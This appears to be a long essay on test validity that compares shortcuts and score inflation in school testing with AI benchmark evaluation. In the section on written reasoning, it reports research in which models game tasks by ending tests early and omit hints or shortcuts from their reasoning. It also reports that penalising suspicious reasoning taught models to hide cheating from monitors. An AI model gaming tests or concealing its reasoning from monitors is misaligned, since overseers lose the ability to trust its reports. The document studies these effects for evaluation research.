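One response shows how a model can infer a missing question. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The response identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, which suggested two possible questions. It rated a question about renewable resources as more likely and chose trees. Grouping the options required some knowledge of science, but the choice between the two questions depended on a judgment about which one examiners would be more likely to ask. The 1965 outline of test-wiseness lists a similar skill, considering the test author's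 intent.

When a model inferred a question and then answered correctly, its question matched the original 83 per cent of the time on ARC and 77 per cent on MMLU. When its answer was wrong, the figures were 9 and 13 per cent. This difference strongly suggests that the models succeeded by reconstructing the questions, but the match could arise in other ways. A model that picks "trees" for a poor reason and then writes a question to justify the choice will probably write one about renewable resources. The model may also have seen the item in training. None of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word, but the researchers could not rule out contamination. Overall, responses that tried to infer the question were about as likely to be right as those that did not.

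### An engine among kitchen objects

Another ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a chemical reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The right answer is the engine, because it burns fuel. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, explaining that the other three belong in a kitchen.

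Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so the item still tests the same chemistry, but all four objects now belong in a kitchen. Gemini used the same odd-one-out strategy and chose the glass bottle, which is wrong. The original item breaks the standard question-writing rule that options should be similar in kind, and the replacement fixes this. This is one item and one model, so it shows how an evaluator might test for a clue but not how many ARC items contain one.

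Picking the odd one out worked on both the tree and engine items, but for different reasons. Trees are the right answer because they are renewable, whereas the answer to the engine item stood out because it is found outside a kitchen, which has nothing to do with chemistry. A question writer cannot remove the difference in renewability without spoiling the question, because the right answer has to differ from the others in the property being tested. She can only make the difference less obvious by giving the other options distinctions of their own, as aluminium has in the tree item.

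### Telling a bad item from a relevant skill

Whether a strategy is acceptable depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that rejects a food chain because spiders don't eat grass is using the knowledge that a school science benchmark is supposed to measure. In a reading comprehension test, a reader who rejected the same food chain from general knowledge would gain a mark without having shown any comprehension of the passage. Reconstructing a missing question may be impressive, but it takes more than knowledge of science, so a science score that depends on it also measures another skill. Balepur and colleagues are right that partial-input success is not always a flaw, but even a skill more advanced than the one an item was meant to test can be construct-irrelevant.

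A high score without the question is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has the question. Balepur and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on the same items with the questions restored. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options, but when they mentioned a shallow cue, they had usually solved the problem already. Earlier research on natural language inference similarly concluded that systems able to ignore the premise did not necessarily do so when they had it.

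An evaluator who suspects that an item contains a clue to its answer can remove the clue without changing what the item tests. If a model shown the whole edited question still answers correctly, it didn't need the clue. If its accuracy falls sharply across many items edited this way, the clues accounted for part of its original score. This method works only if someone has already identified the clues and the edits don't make the items harder in other ways.

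In a second test, which does not require identifying the clue, the evaluator keeps the options and changes the question so that a different option is right. If the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one version could ask for the renewable resource and the other for the metal. A model that always gives the same answer to the same options can get at most one of the two right. A model that chooses at random between trees and aluminium will get both right only a quarter of the time. A model that gets both right on most pairs must be using the questions. It could still have memorised the original item, but it is less likely to have memorised the new one.

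Neither test shows that the remaining marks reflect the intended ability. To check that, an evaluator needs test-takers already known to differ in that ability. Ready and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Gray Oral Reading Test, which is meant to detect reading difficulties. Students could answer 56 of the 65 questions at above-chance rates without the passages. When everyone had the passages, children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on questions of this kind, so these questions failed to detect their difficulty. They did worse on the questions that required the passage.

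Benchmark makers could run a similar comparison by training one of two copies of a model on chemistry material that doesn't resemble the benchmark. They would then test both copies on complete chemistry items, including some that models can answer from the options alone. If the training raised scores on those items as much as on the others, those items would be measuring chemistry even though models can answer them without the question. If it raised scores only on the items that need the question, the items answerable from the options alone should not count towards a chemistry score.

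## Whether stating an idea shows the ability to use it

A model that answers a complete chemistry question without help from clues may still only be repeating something it has read. Similarly, some students can recite Newton's third law, that two objects always push on each other with equal force, but cannot use it. In a question from a 1992 physics test, a truck collides with a small car, and students must decide which exerts more force on the other. The forces are equal, but students who can recite the law often choose the truck.

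### A physics test in everyday language

In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) introduced a test of whether students think about force as Newton did or as they did before they studied physics. They listed the basic Newtonian concepts and the common beliefs that conflict with them, then chose questions to cover both. About half the questions came unchanged from an earlier test. The 30 multiple-choice questions are about familiar situations and use ordinary language. According to *Evaluating Concept Learning*, a University of Maryland presentation, the wrong options come from research on the answers students most often give.

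Questions that include common misconceptions among the wrong options are hard to answer by test-wiseness. A student who believes that heavier objects push harder sees that belief among the options and has no reason to look for clues, so she can easily score lower than she would by guessing at random.

Hestenes and colleagues reported that conventional teaching changed such beliefs very little, whoever the teacher was. They concluded that most students got through the course by memorising isolated fragments.

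Eric Mazur, a Harvard physicist, doubted that this applied to his own students until he gave them a test of this kind. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or by the way they normally thought about these things. In 1991 he put two problems about electric circuits on the same examination. In one, a standard problem, students had to calculate a current and a voltage in a network of batteries and resistors. In the other, they saw three light bulbs in a row and had to say what would change when someone closed a switch that let the current bypass one of them. The second problem needed no calculation, and a physicist would find it easier.

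Mazur reports in *Peer Instruction* (1997) that the class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the question about the bulbs. About 39 per cent of the students did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the calculation, and only 9 per cent did substantially better. Many had learned a procedure for writing down equations and solving them, which was enough for the usual examination.

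Richard Hake then compared ways of teaching, in *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods* (1998). He collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took the inventory or its predecessor before and after the course. Because classes started at different levels, he calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

g = (after − before) / (100 − before)

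The 14 traditional courses had an average g of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students regularly worked through ideas and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. At those averages, a class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent with traditional teaching and 69 per cent with the other kind.

Hake did not assign the courses at random, and teachers with good results may have been more willing to submit them. A teacher who knows the inventory can also teach to it. But courses that scored high on the inventory also tended to score high on a separate problem-solving test (a correlation of 0.91), so drilling the inventory's questions is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

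### Why a few questions can be enough for people

Examiners who ask a few questions about a concept assume the answers show how the student would handle the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

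They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant statement or example x as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" S is a minimal set of questions with this property:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who answers every question in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. Language models have their own set of interpretations, F_l, some of which may give the right answer to every question in S but wrong answers elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

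"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts the way people do. The paper's definition supports a weaker condition: a test works for models if no model that misinterprets the concept can pass it, even if models' mistakes are nothing like people's. This condition is also weaker than measurement invariance, because it allows some questions to be harder for models than for equally able people. A benchmark maker could meet it by studying models' mistakes and writing questions to catch them, as the makers of the physics inventory did for students.

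Mazur's results are a problem for the human half of the argument, because many of his students did the standard calculation correctly without understanding circuits. That calculation was therefore not a keystone even for people. An examiner has to show that a set of questions is a keystone, and cannot assume so just because a school uses them.

### Defining a concept and then applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Of the definitions, 94.2 per cent were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that required using the concept.

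| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks higher than the others because the researchers doubled it. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, so doubling gives guessing a rate of 1. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the writing tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed 62 per cent.

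In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, the model correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

One objection is that a definition alone is too weak a test, since a teacher would also want to see the student use the idea a few times. The researchers therefore also required correct answers to some classification questions, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more correctly. Requiring these answers improved the results only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard, which a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would meet in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

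The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they give no human failure rates. This is a serious gap because their conclusion is about how models differ from people. Some answers are also debatable. For the psychology questions, behavioural scientists judged whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and a model that disagreed with them may have understood the bias but read the post differently.

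### Whether models contradict themselves

A wrong answer could come from a consistent mistake, like the eight-syllable haiku, or from conflicting versions of the same idea. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether what it had produced was an example. Their score is again twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than guessing.

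GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means that each contradicted itself on nearly a third of the examples. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the official labels on about 24 per cent of the classification questions. Those errors may come from a consistent but different understanding, which would be closer to how people misunderstand. It is also possible that the examples it wrote for itself were easier to classify than the researchers'.

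A second, automatic test started with questions from MMLU, a large academic benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded deliberately wrong answers, so it could not do well by approving everything. The models' grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and the reported rate of 0.62 is double that figure.

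The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken whenever the two conflict. A conflict does show an error, but the error could be a slip in arithmetic or a failure to write a deliberately wrong answer that is actually wrong. A student who marks her own work also makes such errors, without misunderstanding the subject in an inhuman way. The undoubled figure is also a better bound on how often something went wrong.

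All the models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current systems. Self-contradiction nearly disappeared in two of the reasoning models, which suggests that this part of the problem may be temporary. The experiment's design can still be used on newer models, since an evaluator can ask any model to state an idea and then use it, and report the second result separately.

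### Listening to students think

Scores on two kinds of task can show that students lack an idea, but not how they reached their answers. Test makers therefore also study response processes, the steps a test-taker takes to reach an answer, often by asking students to think aloud.

College Board, which publishes the SAT, and the research organisation HumRRO ran a large study of this kind, *The Complex Thinking Required by Select SAT Items* (2020). They analysed 99 interviews with 95 students, who talked through reading, writing and mathematics questions. For each reading question, College Board specialists listed the steps it was meant to require, such as understanding the relevant lines and using them to choose an answer, then looked for each step in the transcripts. If many students answer correctly without all the steps, the question may have a shortcut.

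| Reading task | Students who answered correctly | Correct with every step |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing an inference and choosing evidence for it | 18 of 31 | 18 |
| Giving the meaning of an easy word in a passage | 31 of 31 | 16 |
| Finding values on a graph | 31 of 31 | 19 |
| Combining a graph with a passage | 29 of 31 | 6 |

The specialists had wanted the last question to make students combine the graph and the passage, but either was enough by itself. The score of 94 per cent was therefore poor evidence that students could combine them, although this became clear only from the interviews. On any one mathematics question, no more than six students answered correctly without showing an expected method.

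The vocabulary question is harder to interpret. College Board and HumRRO think it was so easy that students saw no need to explain themselves. But they had said that a vocabulary question fails if students can answer it from memory without using the passage, and many students just offered a synonym. Still, students reread the sentence and tried the options in it, which suggests they made some use of the passage. A partial-input test would help, because students who couldn't see the passage would have to rely on their memory of the word.

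A general weakness of the method is that students can do a step without mentioning it. The specialists had to judge what each remark meant, and they worked for the test's publisher. The students also had above-average scores. The evidence is strongest where the transcripts point to a specific flaw that others can check by reading the question.

### How a model's written reasoning differs

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can read it as they would a think-aloud transcript. Balepur and colleagues did this to find out how models answered without seeing the questions. The reasoning may be more closely connected to the answer than a student's commentary is, because each piece of text a model produces can depend on everything before it. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer, but they may not, and they may leave out some of what influenced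 it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a direct test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Similarly, a student who glanced at a neighbour's paper might not mention it when explaining her answer.

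Reading a model's written reasoning can still make cheating much easier to detect. Naru News also describes OpenAI research on a model that could pass a programming task by ending the tests early. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught this 60 per cent of the time, and one that also read its reasoning caught it 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained another model with a penalty for suspicious reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and its written reasoning no longer showed the cheating.

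Google later produced a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

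If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the first 100 out of its reasoning, and about 46 of the later 126, so the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Students in the SAT interviews faced no such penalty, because they received the same gift card whatever they said. If an examiner took marks off whenever a student admitted to guessing, students would soon admit to it less often, whether or not they guessed less.

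### When written reasoning is good evidence

An admission is more informative than its absence. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a mention of one gave an evaluator a specific thing to check. How much comfort to take from reasoning that mentions no shortcut depends on how many go unmentioned. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20 per cent of a benchmark's items and never mentions one that it did not take:

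| Shortcuts that go unmentioned | Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none |
|---|---|
| 11.2% (start of Google's run) | 2.7% |
| 36.4% (end of Google's run) | 8.3% |
| 75% (Anthropic's hints) | 15.8% |

In the last case, finding no mention of a shortcut in the reasoning lowers the chance that the model used one only from 20 per cent to about 16. An evaluator can estimate what share of a particular model's shortcuts go unmentioned by planting hints, as Anthropic did, but that share may differ between kinds of shortcut.

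A model's written reasoning is better evidence when the model cannot do the task without writing out its steps. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, describes Google DeepMind research that found written reasoning more faithful in such cases. A long calculation is therefore a better test than a question the model can answer at once. The easy SAT questions had a similar weakness, since students answered them without much explanation.

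Evaluators also need to know how the developer trained the model, because rewarding or penalizing its reasoning can change what the reasoning contains. Some models can also adjust their reasoning on request. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than any current model on a test of this ability. Written reasoning is also less informative when models do more of their work without writing anything. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which allows it to operate outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

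Even reasoning that accurately records how a model reached its answer may show only that it recalled the right sentence. A model that quotes Newton's third law before answering the question about the truck has shown only what a pupil shows by reciting the law, plus one application that it may have read many times. An evaluator can learn more by changing the situation, for example to a skater pushing against a wall or a magnet attracting a nail. A model that can use the law should answer that the forces are equal each time, but should not give the same answer about the accelerations, which also depend on mass.

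## Whether score gains in schools carry over to other tests

When scores on a state's mathematics test rise, pupils may have learned more mathematics, or they may only have become better at that test. Education researchers can check by giving an audit test, a second test of the same subject that pupils have not prepared for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests. If the rise appears mainly on the first test, most of it is probably score inflation rather than a gain in ability.

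### Seven kinds of preparation

People use the phrase "teaching to the test" for both good and bad practices. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, therefore set it aside in *Measuring Up* (2008) and distinguished seven kinds of test preparation.

| Preparation | What it involves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | Better materials or methods | Real gains |
| Teaching more | More time on teaching | Real gains, up to a point |
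| Working harder | More effort in school | Real gains, up to a point |
| Reallocation | Moving time towards what the test covers | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Alignment | Matching teaching and tests to the curriculum | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Coaching | Practising small details of the test | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Cheating | Breaking the rules, for example by giving out answers | Inflation |

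Reallocating teaching time is useful when a test reveals a weakness. If ninth-graders cannot solve simple equations, their teacher should spend more time on equations. But that time has to come from something else, and scores become inflated if the neglected topic is an important part of the subject. Coaching can help too, for instance when young children first practise filling in a machine-marked answer sheet.

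The two practices distort scores differently. A pupil who has studied only the tested words does know them, so her score overstates only her knowledge of other words. But if a pupil has learned to solve equation questions by eliminating options, he may know less than his score suggests about even the equations on the test.

### Why alignment does not prevent inflation

To illustrate the problem, Koretz describes a magazine that wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. One applicant knows half of all the words at that level of difficulty and another knows 70 per cent, so they can expect to score 20 and 28. Before the test, someone teaches them both the 40 words. The first applicant pays close attention and learns 18 of the 20 she didn't know, while the second learns only 6 of his 12. They score 38 and 34, so the magazine prefers the applicant with the smaller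 vocabulary.

The test was sound, but teaching the sampled words made them unrepresentative, as in the earlier example of the 500-word list. For the same reason, a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still give inflated scores. Koretz calls alignment "just reallocation by another name".

Suppose a curriculum gives algebra and geometry equal weight, but 80 per cent of the questions on the state test are about algebra. A class can answer 60 per cent of the questions in each topic. Its teacher then moves some lessons from geometry to algebra, and the class improves to 75 per cent in algebra but falls to 45 in geometry:

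Score on the state test: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69

Score with equal weights: 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 45 = 60

The state reports a nine-point gain, although the class has made no overall progress in the curriculum. Alignment kept material from outside the curriculum off the test, but the test could still give parts of the curriculum too much or too little weight. Koretz (2005) concluded in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that policymakers also need attainable targets, several measures of performance and a role for professional judgment.

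### An old test given again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, carried out an audit in a large, high-poverty city district, which they left unnamed by agreement. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. Teachers and officials thought the test results had serious consequences.

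The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which express a pupil's performance as a year and month of school. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at the time of year the district tested.

In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. After the switch to a new test, the median fell to 3.7, but by 1990 it was back to about 4.3. Part of the initial fall could have come from the new test's norms, which were more recent and harder to beat. To rule this out, the researchers gave Test C again in 1990 to 840 third-graders in 36 schools and scored it against its old norms.

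| Median school | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, schools scored about four months lower than they had on the same test four years earlier. When the researchers used newer norms to make Test C comparable with Test B, the Test C median fell to 3.7, about six months below the Test B median that year. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

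The fall on Test C could also mean that the pupils of 1990 were weaker at mathematics than those of 1986. A change in who attended the schools is an unlikely cause, because the share of minority pupils had hardly changed on average. Worse teaching is harder to rule out from Test C alone.

A second audit avoided this problem by comparing the same pupils on two tests in the same year. The researchers wrote an alternative test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of question, including open-ended ones and multiple-choice ones with more than one right answer. They expected these to be harder for everyone, so they put the new test on Test B's scale using results from two other districts where Test B did not have high stakes. In the audited district, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the alternative test in mathematics, or about seven months, and 7 points lower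 in reading.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a version of Test B with different questions (a parallel form) a few weeks after the real test. Median scores on the two versions were within two percentile points of each other in every subject. Low motivation is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, although the extra practice could have hidden a small loss of effort.

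Scores did not fall on the parallel form, a new version of Test B built to the same plan. They should have fallen if teachers had taught only the exact questions on Test B, so the pupils' advantage probably came from familiarity with the kinds of question and topic on the test. A parallel form is therefore a poor audit test, because this familiarity raises scores on both versions.

The reading results are less consistent. The median school scored four months lower on Test C than in 1986, but in 1990 it did about equally well on Tests B and C once the norms were comparable. One possible reason is that reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so they may not have been inflated much. But there was still a gap in reading on the alternative test.

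The results are preliminary and cover one grade in one unidentified district, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. But the mathematics findings are persuasive because two tests with different weaknesses, one old and one newly written, produced similar results.

### Texas and Kentucky

Researchers often check statewide score gains against NAEP, the federal assessment also used for comparison in the Lake Wobegon dispute. No pupil or school gains anything from a high NAEP score. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the assessment can cover more of a subject than a single test paper could.

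In the 1990s, politicians and journalists spoke of a "Texas miracle" because scores on the state's test, the TAAS, were rising so fast. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and it affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour.

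White pupils had the smallest rise on the TAAS (0.31), and about 42 per cent of it (0.13) appeared on NAEP. For the group with the largest rise, the share was about 31 per cent. Even the NAEP gains may have had little to do with the Texas system, because reading scores rose by a similar amount across the country.

Gains carried over better in fourth-grade mathematics. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national rise, although their TAAS gains were larger. Score inflation and real learning can therefore occur together.

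Score inflation can also mislead people about inequality. In 1998 the average white fourth-grader in Texas was one standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in reading on NAEP, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Some of the difference between the two tests may be a ceiling effect among strong pupils. But a ceiling would also have held down the average TAAS gain, so it cannot explain why TAAS scores rose faster than NAEP scores.

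Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three tests that the state did not use. Schools that did well on one of these usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics was almost uncorrelated with its average on a different mathematics test (0.02). With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5, but even 0.5 is well below the correlations among the other tests. The schools were not a representative sample, so the researchers were reluctant to generalise from this result.

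In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, a national test, according to an article in Education Week (2008). The state test was meant to measure similar aspects of proficiency to NAEP, so a difference in content is a less convincing explanation for the gap. It was also part of a programme based on curriculum standards, and aligning the test with those standards was supposed to prevent score inflation.

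### Predictable questions

Teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test. Koretz made this point in another Education Week article (2008), listing content, format, style and scoring as things a teacher might predict. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined two states' tests for predictable features that could allow such inflation.

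Texas released the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next year, but Klein and colleagues note that the new versions used similar question types, terminology and graphics. A teacher who worked through old tests could make a good guess at what the next questions would look like, even though she would not know any of them. Some schools also hired outside contractors to help pupils prepare.

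A state law also required New York to release all its test questions. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* reports that between 2007 and 2009, the tests made students who had learned little appear to have learned more. Koretz, who led an analysis for the state, suggested two possible causes. Test preparation may have inflated scores, and the released questions made that preparation easier. There may also have been a technical error in keeping the tests equally difficult from year to year, which is harder when every old question is public. If a test becomes easier without anyone noticing, scores rise even if teaching has not changed.

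### Chicago's two tests

Brian Jacob, a public policy researcher, studied what happened in Chicago when a test suddenly gained serious consequences. In 1996 the city began holding back pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who scored below a minimum on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading.

*High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's summary of the study in Education Next, reports that by 2000, Iowa test scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than earlier trends predicted. Scores in other Midwestern cities stayed roughly level after 1996, so the policy probably caused the rise.

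Chicago pupils also took a state test that had no such consequences. Over the 1990s, they improved by about as much on it as on the Iowa test, which suggests that the gains carried over. But in grades 3 and 6, state test scores were already rising before the policy and did not rise faster afterwards, so a comparison with the earlier trend shows little or no effect of the policy. How much of a gain seems real can depend heavily on whether a researcher compares scores with their starting level or with their earlier trend.

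Jacob does not think either comparison is conclusive. The Iowa test emphasized computation more, while the state test emphasized problem solving more, so teachers could have really improved pupils' computation without raising their state test scores much. Pupils also had a new reason to try hard on the Iowa test and perhaps less reason to try on the state test.

He therefore looked at which kinds of Iowa questions pupils had improved on. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving, as one would expect if teachers had moved time towards basic skills. In reading, the rise was about 5 points for every kind of question. More pupils also finished the test, since blank answers earned no points, but guessing explained only a small part of the gains.

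Koretz had written that better performance on a test's sample of questions matters only if it indicates greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob disagrees, arguing that children who become better at adding fractions have learned something useful even if their overall score gains do not carry over to another test. Both can be right, because improving at one skill is different from mastering the subject. Chicago had good evidence that its pupils had become better at computation, but much weaker evidence that their mathematics as a whole had improved by 0.3 standard deviations.

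### The current national estimate

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most recent nationwide comparison, examined two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It left out states that had changed their test or its standards during a two-year period, and its main estimates excluded the pandemic years. In the remaining 628 comparisons, scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more on state tests than on NAEP every two years.

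| Period | Average change on state tests | Average change on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.094 | +0.026 |
| 2011–13 | +0.043 | +0.033 |
| 2015–17 | +0.023 | −0.013 |
| 2017–19 | +0.019 | −0.035 |
| 2022–24 | +0.044 | −0.006 |

The table omits 2013–15, when most states were changing their tests. In 2009–11, a little over a quarter of the average gain on state tests also appeared on NAEP, and in 2011–13 about three-quarters did. In the later periods, average scores rose slightly on state tests but fell slightly on NAEP, so none of the gain carried over.

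A difference of 0.05 over two years is small and would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If it continued for ten years, it would add up to 0.25 and move the same pupil to about the 60th percentile, but states often replace their tests before that can happen.

Two earlier studies each found a larger difference of 0.08 standard deviations, one in 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other in four states in the 1990s. Score inflation may have slowed since then, but the studies covered different states and used different methods.

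### How much of a state's gain is real

State tests still contain useful information about which states are improving. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the correlation between true two-year changes on state tests and on NAEP is between 0.74 and 0.83. States that improve more than others on their own tests therefore usually improve more on NAEP too. The gains on state tests could still be inflated, because adding 0.05 to every state's gain would leave the correlation unchanged.

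That estimate corrects for noise in both tests. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, so chance affects who is in the sample. State tests include nearly everyone, but their questions change from year to year. States use a limited number of repeated questions to put each year's results on the same scale, and an error in this step shifts the whole state's average. If these errors were ignored, the correlation for recent years would be only 0.58.

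The researchers' figures also allow a forecast of a state's NAEP change from the change on its own test. With their averages for 2015–19 and 2022–24, it is roughly:

Expected NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state test change − 0.029)

If a state reports a two-year gain of 0.129 standard deviations, 0.10 above the average, its expected gain on NAEP is only about 0.008. Each additional 0.10 on the state test raises the expected NAEP gain by 0.026, about a quarter as much.

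An unusually large gain is often partly luck, so the other three-quarters is not all inflation. For example, a state's repeated questions may happen to make its new test look harder than it was. By the same estimates, a state that knew its true gain on its own test could expect about 43 to 54 per cent of any extra gain to appear on NAEP. An exceptional rise therefore probably means that pupils are improving, but by much less than their state test scores imply.

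### Explanations other than inflation

Even the gap that remains after allowing for noise may have causes other than score inflation. States choose their own curriculum standards, and a state test may measure things that NAEP does not. In the algebra and geometry example, the rise from 60 to 69 would be real if the state had decided that algebra deserved 80 per cent of the weight, and inflated only if people took it to describe a curriculum that weighted the two topics equally.

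Differences in content may matter more in reading than in mathematics. The gap between state tests and NAEP is slightly larger in reading, and their trends agree less closely. In the 1991 study, by contrast, mathematics scores seemed more inflated than reading scores. State tests of English sometimes cover skills outside reading, so pupils could improve on them without reading any better.

Low effort on NAEP is a weaker explanation for the difference in trends. If pupils take NAEP less seriously than the state test by the same amount every year, their NAEP scores will be too low, but the trend will still be accurate. For the gap to grow, effort would have to fall over time on NAEP or rise on the state test. A rise is plausible in Chicago, where pupils suddenly risked repeating a year.

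Changes in who takes the tests can also affect the comparison. Over time, Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from testing, and more pupils dropped out or repeated a grade. Klein and colleagues think these changes may have raised the state's NAEP averages, in which case the real gains in Texas were smaller than the NAEP gains.

Researchers can distinguish some of these explanations by changing one feature of the audit test at a time. If pupils do worse when the format changes but the topics stay the same, as they did on the 1991 alternative test, coaching or familiarity with the format is a likely cause. If they do worse only on topics that the first test rarely covers, teachers have probably shifted time away from those topics. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the size of the gap alone.

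## Whether benchmark gains carry over to fresh problems and real work

Researchers can audit an AI benchmark much as they audit a state test. Some audits use new problems in the style of the benchmark. Others use freelance projects or office work, which also shows whether the benchmark measures anything an employer would need.

### New problems for an old benchmark

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) carried out an early audit of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they commissioned writers to look at sample GSM8K problems and produce 1,205 new ones of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families showed signs of having learned GSM8K in particular. Many of the strongest models of the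 time did about equally well on both sets.

GSM1k was a good check for memorised answers but a weaker one for other preparation, because its problems imitate GSM8K's. A model that had practised on thousands of GSM8K-style problems could do well on GSM1k and still struggle with the same arithmetic in another setting. The parallel form in the 1991 school audit had the same weakness, since it could not measure how familiar pupils were with the kinds of question.

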